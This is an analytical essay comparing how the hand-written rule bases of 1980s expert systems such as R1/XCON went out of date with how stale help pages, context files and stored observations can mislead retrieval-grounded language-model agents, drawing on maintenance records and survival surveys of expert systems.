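# What the decay of expert-system knowledge bases predicts for retrieval-grounded agents

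## Two ways to supply a program with written knowledge

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying hand-written rules to the facts of a case. Such programs dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), and companies used them for tasks such as configuring computers and interpreting measurements from oil wells. Many later became costly to keep correct or fell out of use. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned that some projects ended suddenly when their sponsors realized too late what further development and maintenance would cost.

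Some programs now rely on written knowledge again, in a different form. An agent, in current usage, is a language model that acts through tools, for example by opening files, running commands or querying a database. Many agents depend on text that people write and must keep current, such as help pages, project instructions and stored notes. A retrieval-grounded agent is one that bases its work on maintained text of this kind.

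The history of expert systems may not be a good guide to the future of retrieval-grounded agents, because the two kinds of program use written knowledge in very different ways. The familiar account of the 1980s, in which expert systems failed because their rules went out of date, may also be wrong.

### Rules, facts and an engine

MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, is the standard example of an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and associations for a subject. The inference engine is the general-purpose code that applies them to a case. MYCIN's knowledge consisted mostly of production rules, statements of the form "if A and B hold, conclude C".

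The engine links rules into chains. Suppose one rule leads from A to B and another from B to C. Forward chaining starts from the data, inferring B from A and then C from B. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from the goal of establishing C, works back through the rules that could establish it, and ends by asking the doctor whether A is true. In either direction, a single false rule can make the conclusion wrong.

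Expert systems kept their rules separate from the engine so that the rules would be easy to update. The MYCIN chapter's definition of an expert system includes enough flexibility to take in new knowledge easily.

R1 did a more commercial job. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes how the program checked and completed customers' orders for VAX-11/780 computers at Digital Equipment Corporation. A typical machine had about 90 components, with many constraints on how they could fit together. (Digital later ran the program under the name XCON, and its growth and upkeep are a story of their own.) One of R1's rules, in plain English, comes to this:

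> *If* the current task is assigning devices to modules on the unibus (a shared connection for peripheral devices), a disk drive with two ports is unassigned, two controllers of the type it needs have no devices, and working memory holds both that controller type and the number of devices those controllers can support, *then* assign the drive to both controllers and record that the two belong together and support one device each.

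While the program processes an order, working memory holds the component descriptions, the partial layout and a marker for the current subtask. On each cycle the engine compares the rules with working memory, selects one whose conditions hold and carries out its action. The action changes working memory, so a different set of rules matches on the next cycle. In the validation tests of late 1979, R1 applied an average of 1,056 rules per order.

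Sometimes several rules match at once. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the order in which rules were applied often made no difference, but that R1 relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one match uses all the data of another and more, the engine chooses the more specific match.

In June 1980 R1 had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration, and a separate database describing 420 components. Digital's written knowledge was therefore split between the rules and the database, and a change to a product could make either wrong.

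Feigenbaum, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), described the knowledge engineer as someone who applies the tools of AI research to problems that need experts' knowledge. In practice, the knowledge engineer interviews experts and turns their answers into entries the engine can use. For R1, McDermott did this job himself. He ran orders through the program and showed the results to Digital's configuration experts. When an expert spotted a mistake, the two worked out when R1's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. McDermott then wrote a rule to correct the mistake, and usually several more for related situations the expert had thought of. R1's knowledge tripled within five months. McDermott found that the experts could apparently supply missing knowledge only when they saw R1 make a mistake for lack of it.

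Writing knowledge as formal rules was slow everywhere. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" in which experts often could not put their tacit knowledge into words, and even when they could, converting it into formal rules took long collaboration. A language model removes much of the conversion because it can use a sentence more or less as the expert wrote it. This makes adding knowledge much easier, but the sentence can still become false when the facts change.

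### How text reaches a language model

A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numerical weights that training sets. An unaided answer relies on this knowledge alone. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over the years, writes it as $a = f(q)$, where $q$ is the question. With a set of documents $D$ in the input, the answer becomes $a = f(q, D)$. Comparing the two answers shows what the documents changed.

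Knowledge a language model learns in training is hard to edit. In an example from *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a model's internal representation of the identity of Google's chief executive doesn't change until someone retrains the model or a large part of it. An expert system's knowledge base is explicit, so a person can open it and change a line. A person can also edit text supplied to a language model, and there are three main ways to supply it.

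**Retrieved documents.** Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant documents at question time and placing them in the model's input. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, treats the result as a product of two probabilities. In the standard form, for a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a set $D$ of fetched documents:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d \in D} P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d)$$

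The first factor is the chance of retrieving document $d$, and the second is the chance of the answer given that document. (Many systems skip the sum and put the best matches into the input together.) An outdated page does harm only if the retriever finds it and the model then relies on it, so a system can stop it at either step. But the formula has no separate term for whether the document is still accurate, so a system has to account for this within one of the two factors.

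**Context files** are text files, usually with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) calls them the most common, and often the only, way to configure a coding agent for a particular repository. For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. About three quarters covered test procedures, and 68% described the software's architecture. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, requires no particular fields.

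Coding agents differ in when they load files. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that several don't load files in subdirectories until the agent opens something nearby. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts the main file as a message directly after the system prompt and does not reread it on every turn. According to Anthropic's support pages, an edit made mid-session usually takes effect only in the next session. A correction made quickly can therefore still fail to reach an agent that is already running.

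Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also describes "auto memory", in which the model writes itself notes based on a user's corrections and loads them in later sessions. Within a session, the results of earlier tool calls also stay in the model's input. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) treats these results as snapshots, because a file may change after the agent reads it while the old copy remains in the conversation.

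### A refund period that changes

Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days after purchase. On 1 March it cuts the period to 14 days for all new purchases, but nobody updates the old entries. Later that spring, a customer asks to return something bought 20 days ago, and the correct answer is no.

| Form | The old entry |
|---|---|
| Production rule | IF a customer requests a refund AND the purchase is at most 30 days old THEN approve it |
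| Help page | "You can return any item within 30 days for a full refund." |
| Line in a context file | "Accept refunds up to 30 days after purchase." |

The expert system approves the refund because its working memory contains a request and a purchase 20 days old, which meet the rule's conditions. It will keep approving refunds for purchases between 15 and 30 days old until someone edits the rule. Adding a rule that refuses refunds after 14 days won't fix this if the old rule remains. Both rules match on day 20, both use the same data, and a preference for the more specific rule can't decide between them.

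With the help page, the outcome depends on which version the agent retrieves. Suppose the shop has published a new page and left the old one online. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which a policy changes from 30 days to 60, and notes that a similarity search scores the two versions nearly alike. The agent may receive the new page, the old page or both. If it gets only the old one, it will probably approve the refund. If it gets both, it must work out which number applies. The model's training is unlikely to help, since it probably contains nothing about this shop.

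The context file matters when a developer asks a coding agent to write an email reminding customers of the refund deadline. The agent may well read the shop's code, which already uses 14 days. But Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, point out that the agent receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and that developers train models to rank instructions higher to protect against malicious text in files and web pages. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", yet Xu and Wu report that Claude Code precedes it with an instruction to follow the contents exactly. "Accept refunds up to 30 days after purchase" sounds like a command, but it also describes how the shop worked when somebody wrote it, so it can become false.

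An agent's stored observations can be out of date even when every file is current. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop where an agent reads a free-shipping threshold of 100, and someone then lowers the setting to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relies on its old reading and answers that the order does not qualify. Better upkeep of the settings file would not have helped, because the file was already correct.

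So the expert system fails in a uniform way that an engineer can trace to one rule. An agent fails less consistently. It may detect a contradiction and recover, which the rule engine could not do, or it may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. This inconsistency makes a bad entry harder to find from the errors it causes.

### Stale, incomplete and never correct

Knowledge is stale if it was once correct and no longer is. The 30-day entry became stale on 1 March. If the shop's policy had always been 28 days, the entry would have been wrong from the start rather than stale. If the shop starts selling gift cards and no entry covers refunds for them, its knowledge is incomplete, even if every existing entry is true. A changing world therefore produces both stale and missing entries, and a maintainer who checks only the existing entries won't find the missing ones.

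The historical records do not always separate outdated knowledge from knowledge that was wrong when written. McDermott writes that when Digital's staff sorted problem reports about R1 in 1980, their classes included incorrect configuration knowledge and incomplete configuration knowledge. Outdated rules and miswritten rules both counted as "incorrect," so error counts from that period can easily overstate staleness.

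Knowledge bases can also become obsolete. Bobrow and colleagues describe Darn, a prototype at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a computer's disk unit. Work on it paused for three months, during which a simpler disk replaced the troublesome one. This made the knowledge base useless, although its rules about the old disk were presumably still true.

For observations, Liu and colleagues give an exact definition. Let $o_i$ be what the agent got by reading a resource $R$ at step $i$. The observation is stale at a later step $j$ if it is still in the agent's input and

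$$o_i \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R).$$

Any mismatch counts, even a trivial one. A mismatch is harmful only when the agent treats the old reading as current and produces an output that conflicts with the new one.

Help pages and rules are harder to test, because often there is no single resource to read again. It would help if they had a validity boundary, which states explicitly when a piece of knowledge stops applying. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) labels each document in part of its test set with the period when it was valid, so the same text counts as applicable on one date and superseded on another. "30 days, for purchases before 1 March" contains such a boundary, but "Last updated in January" doesn't, since an old page may still be correct. Bobrow and colleagues observed the same gap in the common kind of expert system, whose explicit rules often left the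 limits of the knowledge unstated.

### What would count as a prediction

Expert systems and retrieval-grounded agents both contain text that can go out of date, but that similarity alone is not enough to predict how agents will fare. Whatever caused expert systems to decline must also apply to agents. If they declined because translating expertise into rules was so laborious, their history is of little use for predicting what happens to agents that take plain sentences. If they declined because their subject kept changing and no one was responsible for correcting the entries, the same can happen to a folder of help pages. If companies dropped them for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rules, their disappearance is not evidence about stale knowledge.

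There also has to be a measurable effect. One way to measure it is to count the context files that refer to code that no longer exists, and to record how long those references remain. Another is to test how outdated text changes a model's answers. Ahmed and colleagues take only the questions that a model answers correctly unaided, add an outdated document, and count how many of those answers become wrong. They also run the test with a matching up-to-date document, which separates the harm of outdated text from a general inability to use documents. This measure would not work for the refund question, because the model has no correct unaided answer to begin with. The fair comparison there is between answers given with the old help page and answers given with the new one.

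The two measurements can give different results, because a repository may contain many outdated lines that no agent acts on, while one wrong number in a much-used file can cause the same mistake every day. The prediction would be wrong if context files stayed accurate without maintenance, or if agents reliably ignored outdated text.

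## The record of XCON, a large rule base at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment renamed R1 as XCON and relied on it for years to check and configure customers' orders. The company's engineers and their partners at Carnegie Mellon University wrote about maintaining it as they did the work, which makes XCON probably the best-documented large rule base of the 1980s. Their accounts help separate how often the knowledge had to change from how hard each change was to make, both of which made maintenance expensive.

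### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott, who built the first version of XCON, recorded its size up to the end of 1980. Polit (1984), a member of Digital's AI Technology Group, continued the account in *R1 And Beyond*. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the latest count.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for a demonstration | McDermott |
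| September 1979 | about 750 | End of the main round of interviews with experts | McDermott; Polit gives the same number for delivery in 1980 |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | After seven months of additions | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over | Polit |
| 1983 or 1984 | 2,500 | Regular use in manufacturing | Polit |
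| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor | Soloway and colleagues |

The drop in 1980 came from a rewrite in OPS5, a new version of the rule language that Carnegie Mellon had developed for programs of this kind. The work took about four person-months. About 100 rules that only tested whether a subtask was finished turned out to be unnecessary, and the new language made another 50 redundant. The team removed about 150 more by merging duplicates, simplifying, and replacing groups of narrow rules with general ones, then added about 50. The new version had a third fewer rules but could do some things the old one couldn't, so rule counts are a loose measure of how much the program knew. Another count from 1980, of 772 rules, presumably describes the program before the rewrite.

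By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, which is 3,100 rules a year, or roughly 12 per working day. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) cite a slightly wider estimate from Digital that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. The lower end would mean about 10 rules per working day. The number of edits may have been higher, since a rule that changed three times in a year could be counted only once.

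More than half of the yearly changes were to existing rules, even if every new rule is counted in the half of the rule base that changed each year. The rule base grew by 3,700 rules in the three or four years between Polit's count and 1987, or roughly 900 to 1,200 a year.

### Where the changes came from

McDermott itemized the growth from 500 to 850 rules in the second half of 1980. About 250 of the additional rules gave R1 new abilities, and about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. (A tally of additions leaves out corrections to existing rules, so it says nothing about how many of those there were.)

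One of the new abilities partly reversed something Digital had asked for. In July 1980 a manager at an assembly plant complained that R1 added missing components to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building the program. About one order in five arrived incomplete, and the plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. A diagram that included the extra components was no use for assembly. The solution was to configure such orders twice, with and without the additions, which took about 50 rules. R1's knowledge of the hardware had been correct, but nobody had written down how the plant worked.

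The plant then asked for a way to handle large orders of nearly identical machines, which Digital tailored to a particular customer. That took about 100 rules. Another 100 let the program arrange cabinets in a customer's actual rooms. The original version had assumed an endlessly long room with everything in a straight line, so it couldn't work out the exact length of some cables.

Missing cases were the other large source of work in 1980. Before Digital adopted R1, six experts checked its output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at the company expected that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. Instead, between May and December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports into five classes of roughly equal size: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and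 correct results that people had misunderstood. The first three were faults in the knowledge base, so about a quarter of all orders exposed such a fault.

McDermott attributed these faults to R1's inexperience, since it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. If that is right, most of them were gaps and mistakes that had been there from the beginning and that regular use exposed, so they had little to do with decay.

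Digital's products also kept changing. In October 1980 two Digital engineers extended R1 to the VAX-11/750 computer. Configuring it required much of the same knowledge as configuring the VAX-11/780, but with some different constraints. By the time Polit wrote, XCON configured every VAX-11 system built in the United States and some orders for other machines, and staff continually modified it to handle new options.

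Evidence from AT&T suggests that how often a configurator needs updating depends more on the products than on the use of rules. Wright and colleagues built PROSE, a program that configures telephone equipment for AT&T. PROSE stores its product knowledge mainly as structured descriptions of equipment and uses rules to supplement them, yet some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The engineers complained most about having no control over when updates were due, because a configurator can't produce a valid order for a new product until that product has been added.

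AT&T had a similar problem with ordinary documents. Before PROSE, staff copied ordering information from the official engineering drawings into paper guides, informal spreadsheets and small configuration programs. These copies were often out of date and no longer matched the drawings. Putting the knowledge in one place left fewer copies to correct, but someone still had to update it as the products changed.

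The estimate that half of XCON's rules changed each year covers all maintenance work, including new abilities and corrections of old mistakes. How much of that change was due to outdated rules is unknown.

### Handing the rules to other people

Almost all development took place at Carnegie Mellon until the end of 1980. Digital planned a group of 12 to take over: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to work out how information should flow between the program and the departments that used it.

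Polit writes that most of the group were Digital engineers without expertise in AI, and that none knew the program's language. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. McDermott, however, writes that the maintainers became proficient in OPS5 in about three months on average, and could then make suitable changes whenever a gap in the rules appeared. The two accounts are probably compatible, since taking responsibility for a large program takes longer than learning its language.

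Digital's XSEL was a "seller's assistant" that helped sales representatives tailor an order to a customer's needs and then passed the order to XCON. As with XCON, Carnegie Mellon did the early design and delivered the program, and Digital had to train people to maintain it. The XCON maintainers had no time to look after a second system.

The company responded with a formal program that took about a year to train a new maintainer. Students took a fourteen-week introductory course in AI, then spent nine months as apprentices building expert systems at a university or in one of Digital's AI groups. Polit considered maintenance perhaps the most important step in the life of an expert system and "probably" the most expensive, though he gave no costs.

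XCON had a team responsible for keeping its knowledge correct, and Digital paid to train more people for this kind of work, so neglect is a poor explanation for the trouble that followed.

*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes another handover. The project's Transformation system, which also used OPS5, turned an astronomer's description of an observing program into the detailed parameters that planners and schedulers needed. It went into operation in December 1985, well before the telescope's launch. The main designer maintained the rules for eight months, then passed them to a colleague who had worked little on the project.

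The designer had sorted the rules into files by goal, so all the rules for merging exposures, for example, were together. This gave the new maintainer examples to copy and made faults in merging easier to track down. But it didn't help the maintainer work out what else a new merging rule might affect, which Lindenmayer and colleagues call a formidable problem for anyone who doesn't already know how the rule base fits together.

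### How one rule disturbs another

In OPS5, rules affect one another through working memory, where any rule can create, change or delete the records that other rules depend on. The engine determines the order in which rules run only while the program is running, so that order isn't written down anywhere in the rules.

For example, one of the Hubble rules finds pairs of exposures that the telescope could take in parallel and records each pair as mergeable. Another deletes that record if the first exposure is an acquisition, which the telescope uses to locate its target. Neither rule mentions the other, but changing how the first rule records a pair could stop the second from deleting the record.

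Lindenmayer and colleagues make this kind of link exact. Let $a_{j,x}$ be an action of rule $R_j$, and let $c_{i,y}$ be a condition of rule $R_i$. Then $R_j$ feeds $R_i$ if

$$\exists x\,\exists y:\; p_m\big(f_p(a_{j,x}),\, c_{i,y}\big),$$

where $f_p$ gives the pattern of the record that an action handles, and $p_m$ is true if two patterns match. In plain terms, something the one rule does to working memory could matter to the other. With $n$ rules there are at most $n^2$ such links. The number of actual links divided by $n^2$ measures how tangled the rule base is, and a value of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other.

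Rules that delete records are particularly awkward to add. Suppose rule A creates a record that rules B and C depend on, and a maintainer adds rule D, which deletes that record. If D runs first, B and C may never run, even though nobody has changed them. To add D safely, the maintainer has to check every rule that depends on the record, including rules in other files.

The number of possible links between rules grows much faster than the number of rules. R1's prototype, with 250 rules, had at most 62,500 links, and XCON in 1987 had at most about 38 million. The real numbers were certainly far smaller, because R1's rules belonged to separate subtasks and most of them could never interact, but nobody knows how much smaller. Lindenmayer and colleagues had no measurements even for their own system, because they had not yet built their tool for mapping links.

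A maintainer also has to know what each rule is for. One of R1's rules applies when the program is placing modules in backplanes (boards with slots for them), has chosen a particular kind of terminal interface, has not yet given it any panel space, and has found a backplane with enough free slots. The rule then does only one thing, which is switch to the subtask of verifying panel space. It combines a fact about the hardware, that this interface needs panel space, with a decision about when to check for it. If a later interface needed no panel space, an engineer would have to work out whether other rules depended on that check having been done.

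Because the engine prefers special cases, a new, more specific rule can take over some of the cases an older rule used to handle, often as the maintainer intends, without changing the older rule's text.

McDermott's experience in 1980 seems to contradict all this. He reports that his team added the double configuration of incomplete orders and the handling of customers' special requirements with virtually no change to existing rules, which he took as evidence that rule-based programs can grow piece by piece. Yet in the same article he also warns that piecemeal growth tends to make a knowledge base convoluted and harder for people to understand, and predicts that R1 would need more than one rewrite. It may be easier to add rules for a new situation than to change what the program does in a familiar one, because the maintainer then has to find all the rules that contribute to the existing behavior.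 In 1987, XCON needed a great deal of work to change familiar behavior, and it had about seven times as many rules as in 1980.

### RIME, the replacement language

By 1987 Digital was writing XCON's successor in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Anyone who judged the rule base only by its output would have missed this problem, because the maintainers were making up for it with extra work.

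Drawing on that paper, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) write in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that the functions and roles of rules in large rule bases are usually not well specified, which makes the rules hard to understand and modify. They call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare", though they were recommending a rule language of their own.

Wright and colleagues, citing Bachant's 1988 work, explain that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. Part of Digital's remedy was to divide the rules more clearly into modules so that maintainers could specialize. This reduces how much of the program a person must understand before making a change, but it doesn't slow the rate at which the products change.

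CLASP, the language that Yen and colleagues propose, illustrates what it means to state a rule's purpose. In one of their examples, a rule displays a car's status whenever the driver's door is open. The rule names only the operation, "display status". Separate methods carry it out, for example by warning of low tire pressure or low brake fluid, and the operation specifies how the program chooses among them. To add a battery warning, a maintainer would write another method and leave the rule unchanged. The example is tiny compared with XCON, so it doesn't show that the idea works for thousands of rules.

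The evidence for RIME is limited too. Soloway and colleagues assessed the RIME version of XCON while Digital was still writing it, so they could judge only its potential for easier maintenance. A proper test would wait for a few years of product releases, then compare how long similar changes took in the old and new versions and how often they broke something. Bachant had also worked on RIME, so a favorable verdict should be treated with some caution. Their description of XCON's problems is more convincing, especially since Digital thought those problems serious enough to justify a new language.

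### Savings, and an ending without a record

Claims about how much money XCON saved vary widely. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, gives $25 million a year and adds that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a popular web article, gives an estimate of $40 million for 1986. Both figures are secondhand, and it is unclear whether either accounts for the cost of the maintainers and their training.

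Still, if even the lower figure is roughly right, XCON could have paid for a large maintenance team many times over. High upkeep alone doesn't make an expert system a bad investment.

The Middlesex page also says that Digital needed an expensive rewrite to get the system working again, which sounds as if XCON had broken down. Soloway and colleagues instead describe satisfactory performance and a rewrite to make future changes easier. Their account deserves more weight because they wrote it at the time and Bachant knew the program at first hand. The difference matters because the teaching page is close to the familiar story in which rules decay until the system fails.

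Digital's team was still writing about the program in 1989, when Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* reviewed a decade of lessons from building configuration systems. None of these accounts gives the date or the reason Digital stopped using XCON. XCON is good evidence that a large rule base can become very hard to change, but there is no sound basis for saying that Digital abandoned it because its rules went stale.

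Cases like these also overrepresent successful systems. Digital and the Hubble project could write about long-term maintenance because their systems had survived long enough to need it, whereas a company that dropped an expert system after a few months had much less to report. Nor can XCON's maintenance be compared with that of a conventional configuration program, because Digital's several attempts to write one all failed, so nobody could see how much work it would have taken to keep one up to date. Finding out how typical XCON was requires surveys that follow many systems, including abandoned ones.

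## Studies of which expert systems were abandoned

The best evidence on how long expert systems lasted comes from a telephone survey reported in *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill located an important subset of the commercial applications in a 1987 catalog and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, but about a third were still thriving.

Gill concluded that many expert systems had short lives even though they met their technical and economic objectives, and that the main causes appeared to be managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the project ran into trouble when it moved from development to maintenance, or the organization's priorities changed. The popular account instead blames outdated rules, which either made the answers worse or came to cost more to correct than the program was worth.

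Two of these four causes, losing the developers and failing to hand the program to a maintenance team, leave a company with nobody to fix a rule when a product or policy changes. Gill's results therefore count against the idea that rule bases usually failed despite good maintenance. They don't rule out that neglected systems failed partly because their rules became outdated.

The survival rate for expert systems in general was probably lower than a third, since a catalog of commercial applications would leave out most prototypes that never reached users. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2003), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe Gill's sample as early successes. But losing about two thirds in five years may not have been unusual for software. Judging that would require the five-year survival rate of ordinary business programs from the same period.

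A published report shows only that a system was running when somebody wrote about it, so counting reports is no substitute for following systems over time. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for expert systems in actual use and found few. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* reports 440 systems in use, with 97% of the papers published since 1986. If Gill's loss rate applied to those 440, most stopped running within about five years.

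The failure of the companies that sold expert-system software is a separate matter. Gill notes that a market forecast at $4 billion reached about a tenth of that size. In a Computer History Museum transcript, industry pioneers suggest several reasons why most of these companies did not last, including management, revenue models, a lack of standards and the complexity of the products. Some products survived under another description. O'Keefe and Preece, in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, mention Crystal, which its makers marketed first as a tool for building expert systems and later as a rule-based programming language.

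### Programs that users did not accept

Users might reject a program because its answers are bad, so "lack of acceptance" could partly reflect outdated rules, but some evidence suggests it often had other causes. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, examined how expert systems from the early and mid-1980s had changed their users' work. Research on job design suggests that people will keep using a tool if it gives them more control over a task or makes the task less routine. Gill found significant relationships between how a system changed its users' work and its long-term use, all in the predicted direction.

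O'Keefe and Preece similarly argue that programs that told people how to reach a decision often failed because users preferred to handle problems in their own way and looked for ways around them. Correcting the rules would not have helped, since the users objected to the procedure itself.

### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues followed a much smaller group of systems for longer. They had helped build eight applications at Nokia Research Center between 1986 and 1990, and looked back at them more than a decade later.

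| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | An independent company took it over in 1989 and still sold it |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface remained in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | An independent company took it over in 1992; possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | Mainly experimental use until 1996 |
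| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Regular use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Regular use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding technical documentation | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Analyzing farm loan applications | Possibly still in use at a Finnish bank |

RFT comes closest to the popular account. Its developers collected design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced colleagues elsewhere could use them. Building a prototype was fairly easy, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem. RFT also ran on an expensive workstation, which kept it from reaching many users, and its automatic design was too inflexible for a job in which the goals change along the way. Only its interface for drawing circuits lasted, and Nokia rewrote that for Windows.

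Nokia stopped using DXCON because its fixed telephone exchange business became less important, which is a clear example of what Gill calls a shift in organizational priorities. The system's knowledge had little to do with the decision. Staff had used DXCON to configure several hundred deliveries of exchanges, although the design rules changed often and some operations took half an hour.

CabCon's knowledge was incomplete from the start rather than stale. Customers needed such a wide variety of cables that its rules couldn't generate suitable designs for all of them, and without a graphical interface, engineers found its proposals clumsy to correct.

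MATIAS, a bank's expert system for farm loans, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that large rule bases are soon abandoned. Its few thousand if-then rules, which covered complicated state subsidies among other things, were hard to check and maintain, but the bank may still have been using it about 15 years after work on it began. Most of its knowledge already existed in documents about loan policies and regulations, and developers had to turn these into rules.

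Nurminen and colleagues do not blame outdated rules for the end of any of the eight systems, although they give no reason for the end of DMG. It can also be hard to say whether a system survived. For example, RFT could be counted in a survey as still in use, even though its design rules were gone.

### Changing conditions and narrow programs

In 1997, Hayes-Roth recommended a stable environment and a narrow scope for expert systems. Nurminen and colleagues disagree about stability. All eight of their applications worked in changing conditions, and they consider it unrealistic to expect stability when companies release new products ever more quickly. They believe an expert system must remain useful as its subject changes, because otherwise it will become outdated or need constant maintenance.

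Nurminen and colleagues argue that people can compensate for much of this change. Most of the Nokia programs were for engineers who already knew the subject and wanted help with part of a task. An engineer can overrule an outdated suggestion, or deal with a new requirement by hand until someone updates the program. MATIAS was for staff in bank branches, and they write that ordinary users rely on such a tool more or less blindly. An outdated rule would therefore probably do more damage in MATIAS than in a design tool.

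They argue that a narrow program may give excellent answers within a small area, but a slight change in the subject, such as a new technology, can leave it outside the area where it is needed. They consider a broader program that gives rougher help less exposed to such changes. The argument is plausible, but their eight cases hardly test it because they count only two, DMG and MATIAS, as narrow. DMG lasted about four years, the shortest of the eight, while MATIAS may have been one of the longest-lived.

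The same problem affects their conclusion about stability. They chose these eight systems as successes, though they included RFT, which as a whole never reached many users, and CabCon, which hardly got beyond trials. The eight systems lasted for years in changing conditions, which shows that a system can survive change. Measuring how much change raises the risk of failure would require comparing them with systems that failed early. The authors were also judging their own work, and they acknowledge that their group's culture may have biased the results.

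### Trouble with if-then rules

Nurminen and colleagues are most critical of if-then rules, which they consider a poor way to represent engineering knowledge. Engineers work with objects, formulas and numerical values, which the Nokia group found easier to describe as structured objects. MATIAS was the only deployed application in which rules worked well, perhaps because it dealt with loans, whose terms are already close to rules.

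They also found rule bases harder to maintain than most other forms of knowledge, largely because, as with XCON, changing even one number in one rule requires a thorough understanding of the possible effects.

Nurminen and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance accounts for 70% of the lifetime cost of software. They suspect that the share is higher for knowledge bases because expertise changes often, small changes are difficult to make, and each one may require retesting the whole program. They also warn that a rule base may become inconsistent, even if the facts stay the same, when one expert helps to build it and another maintains it, because the two may see the job differently. They measured none of these costs, so their view is an informed impression.

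In three of the projects (Nokia Planner, RFT and CabCon), the developers eventually dropped the separate knowledge base and built the knowledge into the program itself, after finding that specialized knowledge mattered less than they had expected. This is another way a rule base can disappear without its rules becoming outdated.

### Light upkeep in small systems

Other observers thought expert systems were fairly easy to maintain. For *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins interviewed people at 15 British companies to update a report from 1984. They considered maintaining a knowledge base a serious responsibility but "far less onerous" than maintaining a large program in COBOL, a language widely used for business software.

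The comparison with XCON is lopsided because most of the expert systems studied were small. A typical system took between three person-months and two person-years to build. British Telecom's program for diagnosing faulty office telephones had 270 rules, and British Coal's program for predicting dangerous releases of methane had about 700. XCON had 6,200 rules, so there were far more ways for one rule to interfere with another.

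D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins picked companies likely to have interesting experience rather than a representative sample, and they left out all banks. They found people more willing to talk about their simplest applications. They also write that few companies had much experience of systems in regular use, so their view of maintenance probably rests on only a few years of experience.

Small systems may have been the most common kind. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of which were very small and had a single developer each. If the same was true elsewhere, the heavy upkeep of a program like XCON can't explain why most expert systems disappeared. Small systems had a different weakness, since a developer's resignation could leave nobody who understood the program.

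### Losing an owner

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins noticed that teams usually had two or three members, sometimes including the expert whose knowledge they were recording, so an illness or a departure could do serious damage. Projects also depended on a local manager, whom the 1984 report had called the "father" of the team. When that manager moved to another job, the project tended to decline, and interviewees named this as the main reason some large developments failed.

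Many of the systems in Gill's survey were presumably still running when Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, recommended a remedy. Weitz advised companies to decide who will own a system for its whole lifetime before committing to build the full version, to estimate how often its knowledge will need updating, and to give users a formal way to suggest corrections. In Weitz's example, a program that diagnoses faults in a large machine needs new knowledge when the manufacturer introduces another model or changes a part number. It also needs new knowledge when an aging machine develops new faults, which can happen even if the manufacturer changes nothing.

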